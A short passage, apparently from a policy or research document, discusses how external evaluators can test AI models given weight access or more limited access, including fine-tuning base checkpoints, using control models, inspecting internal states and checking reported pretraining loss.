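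An evaluator with the weights could fine-tune the base checkpoint without relying on the developer's choice of data and method. A suitable control model would help distinguish an ability that fine-tuning recovered from one it newly taught. The evaluator could also examine the model's internal states and use a private set of texts to check the developer's reported pretraining loss.

Evaluators can do some of this work without receiving the weights. They could run few-shot and multiple-choice tests if the developer let them send prompts to the base checkpoint and see its answer probabilities. Fine-tuning and work on internal states could take place on the developer's computers, which would limit the risk of theft. An evaluator who can get only one extra version of the model for testing long tasks should usually ask for the helpful-only one, preferably with permission to fine-tune it.
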